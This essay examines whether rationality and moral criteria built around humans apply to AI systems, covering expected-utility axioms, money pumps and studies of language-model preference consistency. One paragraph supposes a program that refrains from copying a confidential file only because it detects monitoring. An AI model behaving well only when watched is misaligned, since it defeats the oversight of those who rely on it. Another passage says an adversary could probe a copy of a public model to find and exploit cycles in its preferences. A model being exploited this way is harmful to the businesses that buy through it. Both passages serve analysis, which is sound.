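# Whether rationality criteria built around human agents can fairly be applied to machines

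## The objection and the ideas it rests on

A rationality criterion is a condition that a belief, a choice or an agent must meet to count as rational. Two examples are not believing both a claim and its denial, and ranking one's options in a consistent order. Philosophers, economists and psychologists developed most of these criteria with humans in mind. Researchers now apply them to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and people judge what those systems do by moral standards that also developed around human conduct. Some critics object to both practices. They argue that the criteria are biased toward humans, and that a machine's motives and beliefs are irrelevant to judging what it does. The strength of this objection depends heavily on what "rational", "biased" and "judge" mean in it.

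### Criteria for belief and criteria for choice

The view that rationality is only coherence became prominent in the middle of the twentieth century. *Inquiry under bounds*, an essay on reasoners with limited resources, calls this view the Standard Picture, Edward Stein's term, and gives three examples of its requirements: logically consistent beliefs, coherent credences, and preferences that satisfy the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage. A credence is the strength of a belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that it will rain and 0.6 that it will not has incoherent credences, because the two should add up to 1. Requirements on how an agent's states fit together are called coherence norms.

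Rationality requires more than coherence, though. An astrologer's beliefs may fit together well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* points out that when people call belief in astrology irrational, they seem to mean that there are strong reasons against it, presumably in the evidence, and not that every believer must be incoherent. So there are also criteria for responding well to reasons, and an agent, human or otherwise, can be coherent while responding badly to evidence.

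Theorists also distinguish epistemic rationality, which concerns what to believe, from instrumental rationality, which concerns how to reach one's aims. *Normative and Descriptive Rationality* (Besold and Uckelman, 2018) quotes the psychologist Keith Stanovich, who takes epistemic rationality to concern "how well beliefs map onto the actual structure of the world". Instrumental rationality is behaving so as to get what one most wants, given one's physical and mental resources. A commuter who trusts last year's timetable fails epistemically, while one who knows that the train leaves at 8:10, badly wants to catch it and sets off at 8:15 fails instrumentally. Economists, and AI researchers after them, usually define instrumental rationality as maximising expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

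### Success, and what lies behind it

People use the word "rational" in two senses, which Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish in *Are Language Models Rational?*. In the deflationary sense, a system is rational if it does its job, whatever goes on inside. In the representational sense, it is rational only if it has beliefs, aims and intentions that fit together and produce its behaviour in the right way. An investor who turns down a fraudulent scheme because a horoscope warned against signing anything on a Tuesday is rational in the deflationary sense, but open to criticism in the representational sense for relying on a horoscope. A chess program that wins is also rational in the deflationary sense. Judging it in the representational sense requires first establishing whether it contains anything like a belief about the board or an aim of giving mate. This is one reason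 why engineers mostly work with results, since behaviour is easier to see than reasoning, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) observe in *(Ir)rationality in AI*.

Hofweber and colleagues also distinguish being arational from being irrational. A toaster is arational because norms of rationality do not apply to it, so it cannot break them. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that it is not is irrational, because the norm applies and the person breaks it. A machine that contradicts itself is irrational only if the norm applies to it, so the contradiction alone does not settle whether the machine is irrational or arational.

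Most of the current argument is about language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Its developers first pre-train it, adjusting its internal numbers until its probabilities match how text continues in an enormous collection of writing. Then they fine-tune it for other goals, such as making its answers more helpful or truthful, often by using people's ratings of its answers. The chat assistants that the public uses have all been fine-tuned. Hofweber and colleagues hold that a merely pre-trained model is generally arational, but that fine-tuning for truthfulness can bring a model under coherence norms because such training can give it beliefs.

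### The charge of human bias

A critic could start by pointing out that humans devised the criteria to explain and correct creatures like themselves, and had no other reasoner of the same kind to check them against. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) complains that AI research took notions such as autonomy, intention and rationality from human economic and cognitive models, and that few people asked whether they were necessary or even applicable.

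The complaint has a history in AI research, where textbook definitions have taken humans as the measure. Davion (2002), in *Anthropocentrism, Artificial Intelligence, and Moral Network Theory*, collects several, including Marvin Minsky's, on which AI makes machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Early researchers thought abstract reasoning, supposedly the most human ability, was the core of intelligence. Their programs solved fairly advanced algebra problems but could not follow a story fit for a three-year-old. Vision and movement, which humans share with other animals, turned out to be far harder to build than expected. Language models have long since mastered such stories, but the episode remains a fair example of how a flattering view of human intelligence misdirected a research programme. Davion finds the same view in moral philosophy, where the dominant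 tradition treated moral thought as the application of abstract rules, and so as something no other animal could do.

If the critic is right, a machine may fail a criterion without being defective in any way that matters, or pass it without having the property the criterion was meant to detect. This fault is usually called anthropocentric bias, which means judging every mind by human ways of thinking or human test conditions. But a criterion can favour humans in three ways, and the objection is stronger against some than others.

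The content of a rationality norm for machines may be copied from human behaviour. Besold and Uckelman think that this happened in AI. People want machines they can predict and understand, and so machines that reason roughly as people do. But people often reason badly by the standards of logic and probability, as psychologists have been demonstrating since the 1960s. A machine that reasons like a person will fall short of those standards too, and a perfectly rational machine would almost certainly fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. Besold and Uckelman conclude that the norm for machines rests on a description of how humans do reason, while the norm for humans prescribes how they ought to. The argument fits machines meant to be familiar companions. It does not fit a program that schedules freight trains, and Besold and Uckelman themselves set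 aside pocket calculators and projects that aim at mathematically ideal agents. Coherence norms also cannot be copies of human behaviour, because humans keep breaking them, as the argument itself assumes.

A criterion may instead presuppose capacities that only humans have. Himma, in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, grants that dogs act but reserves rational agency for people, because only people can deliberate on reasons. Moral agency, the capacity to act for moral reasons and to bear responsibility for what one does, requires more. On the standard account, which Coeckelbergh (2009) sets out in order to attack it in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility*, a moral agent must choose freely, which takes deliberation, and must know right from wrong, both of which require consciousness. None of these requirements mentions the human species,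 and Kant addressed his moral law to rational beings in general, but they may still exclude every machine. Whether that is unfair depends on whether moral agency needs these capacities. Requiring drivers to be able to see the road is not prejudice, but requiring them to have brown eyes would be. Defenders of the standard account think consciousness is like sight in this respect, while its critics think it is more like eye colour, and calling the criterion "biased" does not help to settle that disagreement.

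A fair criterion may also be tested unfairly. Researchers now run large numbers of psychological experiments on language models, though the experiments were designed for people. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey, describes one collection, CogBench, whose makers have tried seven such experiments on 35 models. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that models look irrational in such studies because the metrics differ from the goals of their training. That explains a low score but doesn't excuse it, since, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi also say, a model's output has to meet clear criteria if doctors or diplomats are to take advice from it, whatever its training goal was. Human judges can also skew the result. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025), readers who believed that AI cannot think tended to overrate the logic of human-written texts,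 and they relied more on resemblance to human styles of reasoning than on objective criteria. Readers who believed that AI can think erred in the other direction.

A critic who shows that a quiz puts language models at a disadvantage has given a reason to write a better quiz, but no reason to regard consistency as a human prejudice. We do need a new criterion when the content of the old one was copied from humans, at least where likeness to humans was never the aim. If a criterion instead presupposes equipment that humans have, we need an argument about what that equipment is for.

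The opposite error is anthropomorphism, or crediting a thing with human mental traits it lacks. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats the two errors as symmetrical, with some people overlooking psychological organisation in a machine because it differs from the biological kind, and others inferring a human-like mind from fluent talk alone. The second habit may have an evolutionary origin. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) relays a suggestion that Barrett took from Stewart Guthrie, that animals are safer if they tend to see agents where there are none, because mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator does little harm, while missing a real predator may be fatal.

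*Mind The Gap* (2026) quotes a New South Wales government framework that says AI agents can "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously", and objects that such language presents regulators with a deliberating agent that does not exist. The objection is a little hasty, because it depends on the assumption that "plan" can only name a human faculty. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a proposal about legal liability, defines agents by complex behaviour that tends to bring about particular states of affairs, without claiming that they want anything. This definition again uses the thin sense of rationality, which leaves open whether a machine has an inner life.

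### Judging the act and judging the agent

The other part of the objection concerns motives and beliefs, and the problem there is the word "judge". Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. We can ask at least four questions about what the tyrant did.

One question is whether the tyrant's act was permissible. It was, and morality in fact demands it, whatever the tyrant's motive. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross held in 1930 that motives never bear on whether an act is right. Another question is whether the act had moral worth, the credit an agent earns by doing the right thing for the right reasons. Philosophers disagree about which reasons those are, but the tyrant earns no credit on either of two views that *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds* (Tal and Tierney 2023) describes. One view requires the agent to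 act because the act is right, and the other requires the agent to respond to whatever makes it right, such as the prisoner's innocence.

Kelly (2018), in *What Is an Excuse?*, distinguishes judging that an act is wrong from judging that the agent is to blame for it. Someone with a good excuse may have acted wrongly without being to blame. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person flips a switch and causes an explosion that there was no reason to expect, and may be blameless for it. Someone can also be blameworthy without having acted wrongly. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, argues that to find someone blameworthy is to judge that their reasons for acting reveal attitudes that impair their relations with others. The prisoner could judge the tyrant blameworthy in this sense without thinking that the tyrant should have carried out the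 torture.

Finally, we can ask what the act lets us predict. This tyrant will presumably keep sparing prisoners as long as reporters are present. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill held that a motive that makes no difference to the act makes no difference to its morality, but that it matters greatly to our estimate of the agent, especially when it reveals "a bent of character" likely to lead to further useful or harmful acts.

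Coeckelbergh supplies much of the best case for the claim that a machine's motives and beliefs are irrelevant. People cannot look into one another's minds, yet every day they hold one another responsible based on how others appear and perform. Requiring a machine to prove its inner states therefore demands something no human has ever done, and Coeckelbergh describes standard moral theory as "tailored to human agency". *Do others mind?* rejects the demand for internal mental states on the same ground. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, do without mental states. They set a threshold on what an observer can record, and count an agent as good if all its actions respect the threshold and as evil if any action violates it. One could add that good intentions in a program would not help a patient who received the wrong dose from it.

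The appeal to other minds proves less than it seems to, because a state can be hard to know about and still matter. Juries often infer intent from evidence, and Coeckelbergh allows that some reconstructions of a crime, including the criminal's point of view, are more adequate than others. Still, the claim about permissibility has support from Ross and Scanlon, who played down motive when they were thinking about people, so leaving motive out of account for a machine does not give it special treatment. The claim is harder to defend for intention, which Mill distinguished from motive. When a critic raised the case of a tyrant who rescues an enemy from drowning in order to torture him, Mill answered that the rescue was the first step of a different and far worse act, and that morality depends entirely on the intention, meaning what the agent wills to do. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention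 and Permissibility*, makes a similar point with a person who reveals an embarrassing truth about someone in front of friends, purely to humiliate. Without that aim, it is no longer clear that the act would be the same.

The claim is false for moral worth, which by definition depends on the agent's reasons. If a machine has no reasons, its good deeds earn it no credit. Blame depends on what the agent is like as well as what it did, and young children and animals are usually thought to lack the necessary capacities. Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argues that AI systems cannot be morally responsible either, because they depend on goals and values that humans built into them. Floridi and Sanders can accept this because they separate morality from responsibility, so a program can count as evil in their sense without that changing who is to blame.

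The claim is weakest when applied to later conduct. Suppose a program refrains from copying a confidential file. It may do so because it has a general policy against copying such files, or because it has detected that someone is monitoring it. The outward act is the same and equally permissible in both cases, but an employer who plans to leave the program unmonitored over the weekend has good reason to find out which explanation is correct. The employer can do this without first deciding whether the program has motives in the full human sense, because something inside the program produced this act and will produce the next one.

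## Consistent choice: the axioms of expected utility

An employer who leaves a program unmonitored over a weekend can predict its behaviour more easily if its choices follow a stable order. Economists have the most developed account of what such an order requires. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out four axioms, or conditions, on an agent's preferences among lotteries, which are options that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities. They proved that an agent that meets all four chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

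- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: an agent who prefers A to B also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, if the other 70% brings the same thing either way. The same goes for any other percentage above zero.
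- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is good enough to beat B, and another is bad enough to lose to it. Someone who would refuse any risk of death, however tiny, for the chance to turn £1 into £2 breaks this axiom.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes the quantity that such an agent maximises as

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(sₐ)

Here a is an act, s is a state the world might be in, Cr(s) is the agent's credence in that state, and U(sₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does a in that state. The sum runs over all the states. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.8, and someone assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with empty hands, 8 to staying dry under an umbrella and 0 to getting wet. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, and taking it has an expected utility of 8, so they should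 take it. For someone who hardly minds rain and assigns 9 to getting wet, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 9.2, so they should leave it. Both people can satisfy the axioms, because utility only measures how much an agent wants an outcome.

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is that breaking them can cost money. Suppose Ana prefers a football ticket to a circus ticket, an opera ticket to a football ticket, and a circus ticket to an opera ticket, each time strongly enough to pay £1 for the swap. She starts with a circus ticket and £20. A dealer swaps her circus ticket for a football ticket, then the football ticket for an opera ticket, then the opera ticket for a circus ticket, and takes £1 each time. Ana now has the ticket she started with and £17. After six rounds she has £2, even though she preferred the ticket she got in every trade. Philosophers call this a money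 pump. A machine with Ana's preferences would lose money in the same way, so the argument doesn't depend on the trader being human.

### In what sense the standard is human

People often break the axioms. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which many do. In the first, people can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they can have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing. Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. The options in the first choice share an 89% chance of $1 million, and those in the second share an 89% chance of nothing. Without the shared part, both choices are between an 11%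 chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million with a 1% chance of nothing, so the independence axiom requires the same preference in both.

Humans wrote the axioms, but the axioms don't describe human behaviour. Bales cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many other animals come closer to satisfying them than people do.

Besold and Uckelman make the contrary case in *Normative and Descriptive Rationality*. They first argue that maximising utility is not enough to make an agent rational, though they observe that AI researchers usually treat the two as the same. Once we use maximising as a standard for whether someone has acted well, it plays the same role as in utilitarian ethics, and acting rationally becomes the same thing as acting ethically. Since we want to keep those apart, rationality must be something more, and they suggest calling a mere maximiser "ethical"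 instead. They add that human rationality, as philosophers understand it, also covers whether we form our values sensibly and whether we have the right ends. In their view, an economist who reduces it to consistent preferences has redefined the word beyond recognition.

The step from maximising to ethics fails because it confuses two meanings of "utility". Utilitarians use the word for everyone's welfare, while von Neumann and Morgenstern used it for a scale of one agent's own preferences. A burglar who picks the house with the most silver and the fewest dogs may be maximising expected utility while acting unethically. The complaint that the axioms are too thin is much stronger. Someone whose only aim is to own as many left shoes as possible can satisfy all four. But that is a reason to add criteria, and Ana would still be wise to make her preferences about tickets consistent.

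In the second half of their argument, Besold and Uckelman claim that the norm for machines describes how people actually reason, since designers want machines that people can understand. They add that human reasoning is the only example of rationality that everyone accepts. They also see a danger in machines that are almost but not quite humanlike, which many people supposedly find eerie (the "uncanny valley"), though the evidence for this effect is mixed.

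Besold and Uckelman weaken this case with a concession in two footnotes. It concerns AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal reasoner devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI weighs every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, and it isn't modelled on human reasoning. Besold and Uckelman call it a perfect reasoner and set it aside as an exception, which they admit is perhaps problematic. The problem is more serious than they admit, because AIXI is a pure case of the utility maximising that they began by attributing to AI researchers in general. Humans don't maximise expected utility, so if that is the field's usual norm, the norm doesn't describe how humans reason.

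### Whether avoiding exploitation forces a machine to obey

The threat of loss might be a reason to apply the axioms to machines, even if likeness to humans isn't. Some writers on AI safety have argued that any agent that breaks the axioms is open to a sure loss, that sophisticated machines will avoid sure losses, and that such machines will therefore maximise expected utility. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem establishes the first premise. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern doesn't involve losses. Money-pump arguments do, but they rest on assumptions that a machine might not meet.

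Thornley mainly challenges completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may prefer neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. For many people it wouldn't, and Thornley calls what they have a preferential gap. A dealer can try to exploit it. Someone who owns the egg and a dollar has no preference between that and the album, so they may accept the album in exchange. They also have no preference between the album and the egg alone, so they may then accept the egg back without the dollar. They have lost a dollar, but their preferences didn't require either swap. They can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. An agent with preferential gaps that follows this policy is safe from every money pump of this kind. Yet it does not maximise expected utility,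 because its gaps violate completeness, one of the four axioms.

Thornley's policy gives an agent a reason to refuse a swap even when it has no preference either way, which answers the objection that a dealer can always lead such an agent through a cycle of trades. But the policy only works for an agent that remembers what it has turned down and whose strict preferences are transitive, so it would not help Ana. Bales treats a preference as nothing more than a disposition to choose, and suspects that on this reading the money pump for completeness succeeds, but does not argue the point at length.

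Bales rejects the larger argument anyway, first because no money pump supports the continuity axiom. The person who refuses every risk of death will pay a penny to remove a risk of one in a billion, which may be foolish but does buy a little safety. Bales also doubts that machines will avoid every pump that does exist. A pump does harm only if someone knows the agent's preferences and has the means and the wish to exploit them, and the axioms don't protect against the lies or better information that swindlers mostly rely on. Avoiding pumps also takes effort that developers could spend on making a system better at finance, and calculating expected utilities over finely described possibilities is computationally intractable. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, and competition has not driven them to stop. Bales therefore expects pressure on machines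 to satisfy the axioms, strongest where exploitation is a serious risk, but no guarantee that they will.

This seems right, but language models may face more of that pressure than people do, because an adversary can practice on a copy of the model. Anyone with access to a public model can offer it thousands of pairs of options, find a cycle in its preferences, and then use that cycle to exploit a business that buys through the same model. Bales makes a similar point in a footnote, that an adversary who got hold of a machine's source code might find the machine easier to exploit.

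### Which thing is the chooser

Ana's story assumes that one person made all three swaps and that her preferences did not change. If three sisters had each made one swap, none of them need have had cyclic preferences. The story also assumes that the circus ticket she ends with is the same option as the one she began with. If she says that a circus ticket is worth more to her once she has seen what else was on offer, then the two tickets are different options, and her choices among the four options do not form a cycle. If we can always distinguish options in this way, no choice is ever inconsistent. Bales also points out that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility if we choose the probabilities and utilities to fit it. A test of consistency therefore has to specify in advance who is choosing and what counts as the same option.

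A person's body and memory usually settle who the chooser is, so we hardly notice the question. A language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and many copies can run at once. Unless a developer adds some form of memory, each conversation starts with no trace of the others. The same question can get different answers, because the program draws each token at random according to the probabilities the model computes. The chooser might be the weights, a single conversation, or the weights together with a developer's instructions.

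A prompt can greatly change a model's attitude to risk while leaving its choices fairly orderly. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, gave a small model, Qwen3, a series of choices between a sure sum and a gamble. By default, it took the gamble almost exactly when the gamble had the higher expected value. When prompted to be fearful, it almost never gambled. Its compliance with the four axioms fell only modestly under such prompts.

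Suppose a shop lets a model buy its stock, and the model makes one of Ana's swaps in each of three separate conversations. No single conversation has gone round in a circle, but the shop is £3 poorer. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, accordingly place the loss from a money pump with the principal, the person or firm for whom the model acts. For a money pump, then, the relevant chooser is everything that spends from one account. Thornley's policy can protect the shop only if the conversations share a record, since otherwise the model has no access to what it turned down in earlier ones. A doctor who asks a model once which of two patients has the stronger claim to a bed is in a different position, because the doctor needs that one answer to come from some reasonable ranking of the claims, whatever the model would have said in other conversations.

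### What the tests on language models show

Economists developed such tests long before language models existed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces them to Paul Samuelson's 1938 work on what purchases reveal about preferences. If a shopper buys basket X when Y costs no more, and later buys Y when X is cheaper, the purchases conflict. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases fits some well-behaved utility function exactly when it contains no such conflict, either directly or through a chain of baskets. In 2023 Yiting Chen and co-authors tested GPT-3.5 this way by giving it budgets to divide, and reported that its choices were more consistent than those of human subjects.

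Later researchers mostly dropped budgets and asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and co-authors fitted a utility score to each outcome, and reported that larger models' choices fitted such scores better. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which borrows the method, gives the formula:

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / (σ√2))

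The μs are the average utilities of the two items, σ is the random variation around them, and Φ turns the result into a probability using the normal curve. If σ is 1 and x's average utility is one point higher than y's, the model should choose x about 76% of the time. Researchers fit the utilities to some of the choices and test how well they predict the rest. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that, across seven recent models and four subjects, such as countries and policies, the utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

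Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated returns and risks, each question in a fresh session. No model favoured an investment with a lower return and a higher risk. But when both options were the same investment, nine of the twelve put almost all their probability on one label, usually the first. To remove this bias, Buchanan and Foster averaged over both orders of presentation before they scored transitivity. Models that ranked A above B and B above C then nearly always ranked A above C, with scores between 0.857 and 1.000, though averaging can produce transitive rankings that the separate answers lack. Adding a third investment that was worse than both of the others also changed the relative odds of the original two. (Economists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is a different condition from the independence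 axiom.)

That danger is a central finding of the newest test, *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave five models short descriptions of wrongs, each violating one of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being, and asked which of two wrongs was worse. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders, using six sets of descriptions that ranged from severe to mild. Across the five models, this gave 60 sets of 21 choices. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they didn't need to repeat questions.

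In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking of the seven principles agreed with the more probable answer on every pair. That is far better than chance, since coin flips on 21 pairs would produce a consistent ranking about once in 400 attempts, though Wasson and colleagues find it disappointing. Only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2, still passed when the researchers required the favoured answer to have at least 90% probability on every pair. Swapping which wrong came first changed the ranking, or whether there was one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one of them, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst of the seven wrongs with the descriptions in one order and as the second least bad with the order reversed.

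Averaging each model's answers over all twelve of its sets gave four of the five models a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst wrong and disloyalty as the least bad. Most people in an earlier human study ranked the same two wrongs worst and least bad. For the three of these models whose separate rankings could be compared, the averaged ranking matched none of the separate ones. A researcher who saw only the averages would have concluded that the models had a shared and rather human moral outlook.

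The comparison with people is less fair than it looks. Wasson and colleagues cite findings that human choices, including moral ones, are transitive under suitable statistical models. But experimenters can only estimate a person's probabilities from repeated answers, so they have to allow for sampling error. Wasson and colleagues could read the models' probabilities exactly, and they failed a set if even one triple violated transitivity. People's moral judgements also shift with the order of the cases, and it is still unsettled whether models' judgements shift more. The models were at a further disadvantage because they had to answer without reasoning first. Tak and colleagues, who tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, found that models consistently complied more when they could reason before answering. So the result of 36 out of 60 may well understate what the same models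 can do with reasoning.

A model might also have several rankings, each consistent, and draw on a different one each time. A group of consistent voters can have inconsistent preferences as a whole. If one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a language model is a similar "parliament of thoughts", because it learned from millions of authors who disagreed. They put all the pairs from lists of 50 items to seven models, varying the wording and the order. One list came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. In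 nearly all their tests, no single ranking with random error could account for the pattern of choices, even with the wording and order held fixed.

This is consistent with the 94.4%. One ranking can predict most of a model's choices while the wrong predictions still form a pattern, which is what Chawla and colleagues were looking for. On the car dilemmas, they estimate that Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking, DeepSeek-R1 14B used nearly five, and the human answers needed between two and three. But the human answers came from a crowd, so that figure doesn't measure how many rankings one person has. The proper comparison would be one person who answered the same questions many times.

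Some of the extra rankings may reflect confusion rather than competing values. DeepSeek-R1 14B also behaved as if it had several rankings when asked which of two American cities is larger, which is a question of fact. Denver is the 19th largest, but the model's main ranking put it 41st of 50 and two lesser ones put it third. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and concede that nothing independent yet confirms the rankings they infer. Wasson and colleagues also tested whether models draw on several rankings. If each of a model's choices follows some consistent ranking, even if the ranking varies, then a model that always picks A over B and B over C must always pick A over C. Only 13 of their 60 sets met the full version of this condition, fewer than the number that fitted a single ranking.

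A model that acts for someone else can also be inconsistent about that person's preferences. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models estimate how much a given person would value various flights, apartments and hotels, and found large inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. Even if a user's own preferences are consistent, an assistant that books travel based on such estimates could make trades that the user would reject.

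## Limited time and memory: one standard or several

Keeping beliefs and choices consistent can take more work than any brain or computer can do. Suppose someone's beliefs involve 140 logically independent claims. Testing those beliefs for consistency with a truth table would take 2¹⁴⁰ lines (about 1.4 tredecillion, a 43-digit number), one for each combination of true and false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* estimates that an ultra-fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. The article mistakenly describes the tredecillion items as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs form only 9,730 pairs. Checking the pairs would be easy but wouldn't be enough, because three beliefs can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Cleverer methods can skip most of the table, but no known method is quick for every large set of beliefs.

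Maximising expected utility has the same problem. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defines a perfectly rational agent as one that maximises expected utility at every instant, given what it has observed so far. But choosing takes computation, and computation takes time, so no such agent, human or machine, exists outside trivial environments. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would run out of time before it found the best move. Cherniak's *Minimal Rationality* (1981) calls having fixed limits on time and thought the "finitary predicament", and points out that it would constrain even a creature with the resources of a whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe.

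### Whether anyone ought to do the impossible

Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that nobody is required to do what they are unable to do. If so, and if no agent can check all its beliefs against one another, then no agent is required to. Some epistemologists conclude that complete consistency is the wrong standard for belief. That conclusion needs a stronger sense of "can", on which an agent can do something only if it can do it reliably. The size of the truth table shows only that nobody can verify that their beliefs are consistent, and someone could still have consistent beliefs by luck or by having few of them.

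Defenders of ideal standards argue that philosophers may begin with an agent that has no limits, just as physicists begin with models that leave out friction. On this view, real agents should come as close to the ideal as they can, so an adult who checks many beliefs for consistency does better than a child who checks few. The comparison is imperfect, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because physicists put the friction back in later, while many philosophers treat the ideal as the final result. Getting closer to the ideal can also make things worse. A chess player with one minute left who tries to calculate every line, as a perfect player would, will lose on time, while one who makes a decent move by feel may win.

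It is also less clear what "can" covers for machines. A person cannot acquire a better memory within days, but a developer may well be able to add one to a program in that time, so the principle may excuse the program without excusing the developer.

### Standards that allow for limits

The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s for a conception of rationality suited to agents with limited knowledge and computing power. His statement of the task, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, refers to the capacities "actually possessed by organisms, including man", so it was not limited to humans. His best-known proposal is satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the example of a person who wants to win at least $5 and has seven gambles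 to choose from. If every payoff of the second gamble is above $5, the person may take it without looking at the other five.

Cherniak wanted to know how rational a creature must be to have beliefs at all. If perfect rationality were required, nobody would have any. If no rationality were required, knowing what someone believes wouldn't help us predict what they will do. Someone might believe that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that they are standing below the dam, and yet never think of leaving. Cherniak therefore requires a believer to make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that would be useful to it. This is plausible, but it sets only a minimum, and an agent with only a minute to think can't use it to decide which inferences to make.

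Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, approached that problem by distinguishing four notions of rationality.

- Perfect rationality: the agent maximises expected utility at every moment, as if thinking took no time.
- Calculative rationality: the agent eventually arrives at the choice that was best when it started to deliberate. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.
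- Metalevel rationality: for each decision, the agent finds the best combination of thinking and acting, counting the cost of the thinking. The difficulty is that working out how long to think also takes thought, and is often harder than the original problem.
- Bounded optimality: the agent runs the program that does best among all those its machine can run.

Russell and Subramanian write the last of these as

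l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

Here M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and **E** is the set of environments it may face, each with a probability. V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in those environments, and "argmax" selects the program with the highest V. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) explains why the definition always has a solution. A finite machine can run only finitely many programs, so one of them, or a small group, must do better than the rest. The best program can still be hard to find. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power of 67,108,864 different programs, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi concede that bounded optimality is often difficult to attain.

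However, designers can do the searching for the agent by comparing programs in advance. Lieder and Griffiths, who apply the same definition to human brains, suggest that evolution and learning have done much of this searching for people. They rate a human rule of thumb by the expected utility of its result minus the expected loss of utility from the time and mental effort it uses.

### The same rule, different advice

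Suppose an exact method solves a problem in 1,000 steps with a result worth 100, and a rule of thumb solves it in 5 steps with a result worth 90. Russell and Subramanian prove that when each step lowers the value of the result by a fixed amount, and an agent can choose among such procedures, the best program is the single procedure with the highest value after that reduction.

If each step subtracts 0.1 from a method's value, the exact method is worth 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 0, and the rule of thumb is worth 90 − 0.1 × 5 = 89.5. If each step subtracts 0.0001, the exact method is worth 99.9 and the rule of thumb just under 90. The two methods are equally good when the reduction is about 0.01 per step. So if the reduction is larger than that for a person and smaller for a computer, the person should use the rule of thumb and the computer should use the exact method. Neither is less rational than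 the other, and criticising the person for not calculating, or the computer for calculating too much, would misapply the standard.

Whether to use an exact method or a rule of thumb depends on how much is lost by taking another step, not on whether a person or a machine takes it. A person with a free month and no better use for it may be right to use the exact method. A computer that has to brake a car within 100 steps should use the rule of thumb, because the exact method would not finish in time. If the deadline is uncertain, the best program may run a quick procedure first, so that it has an answer ready, and then run slower and better ones.

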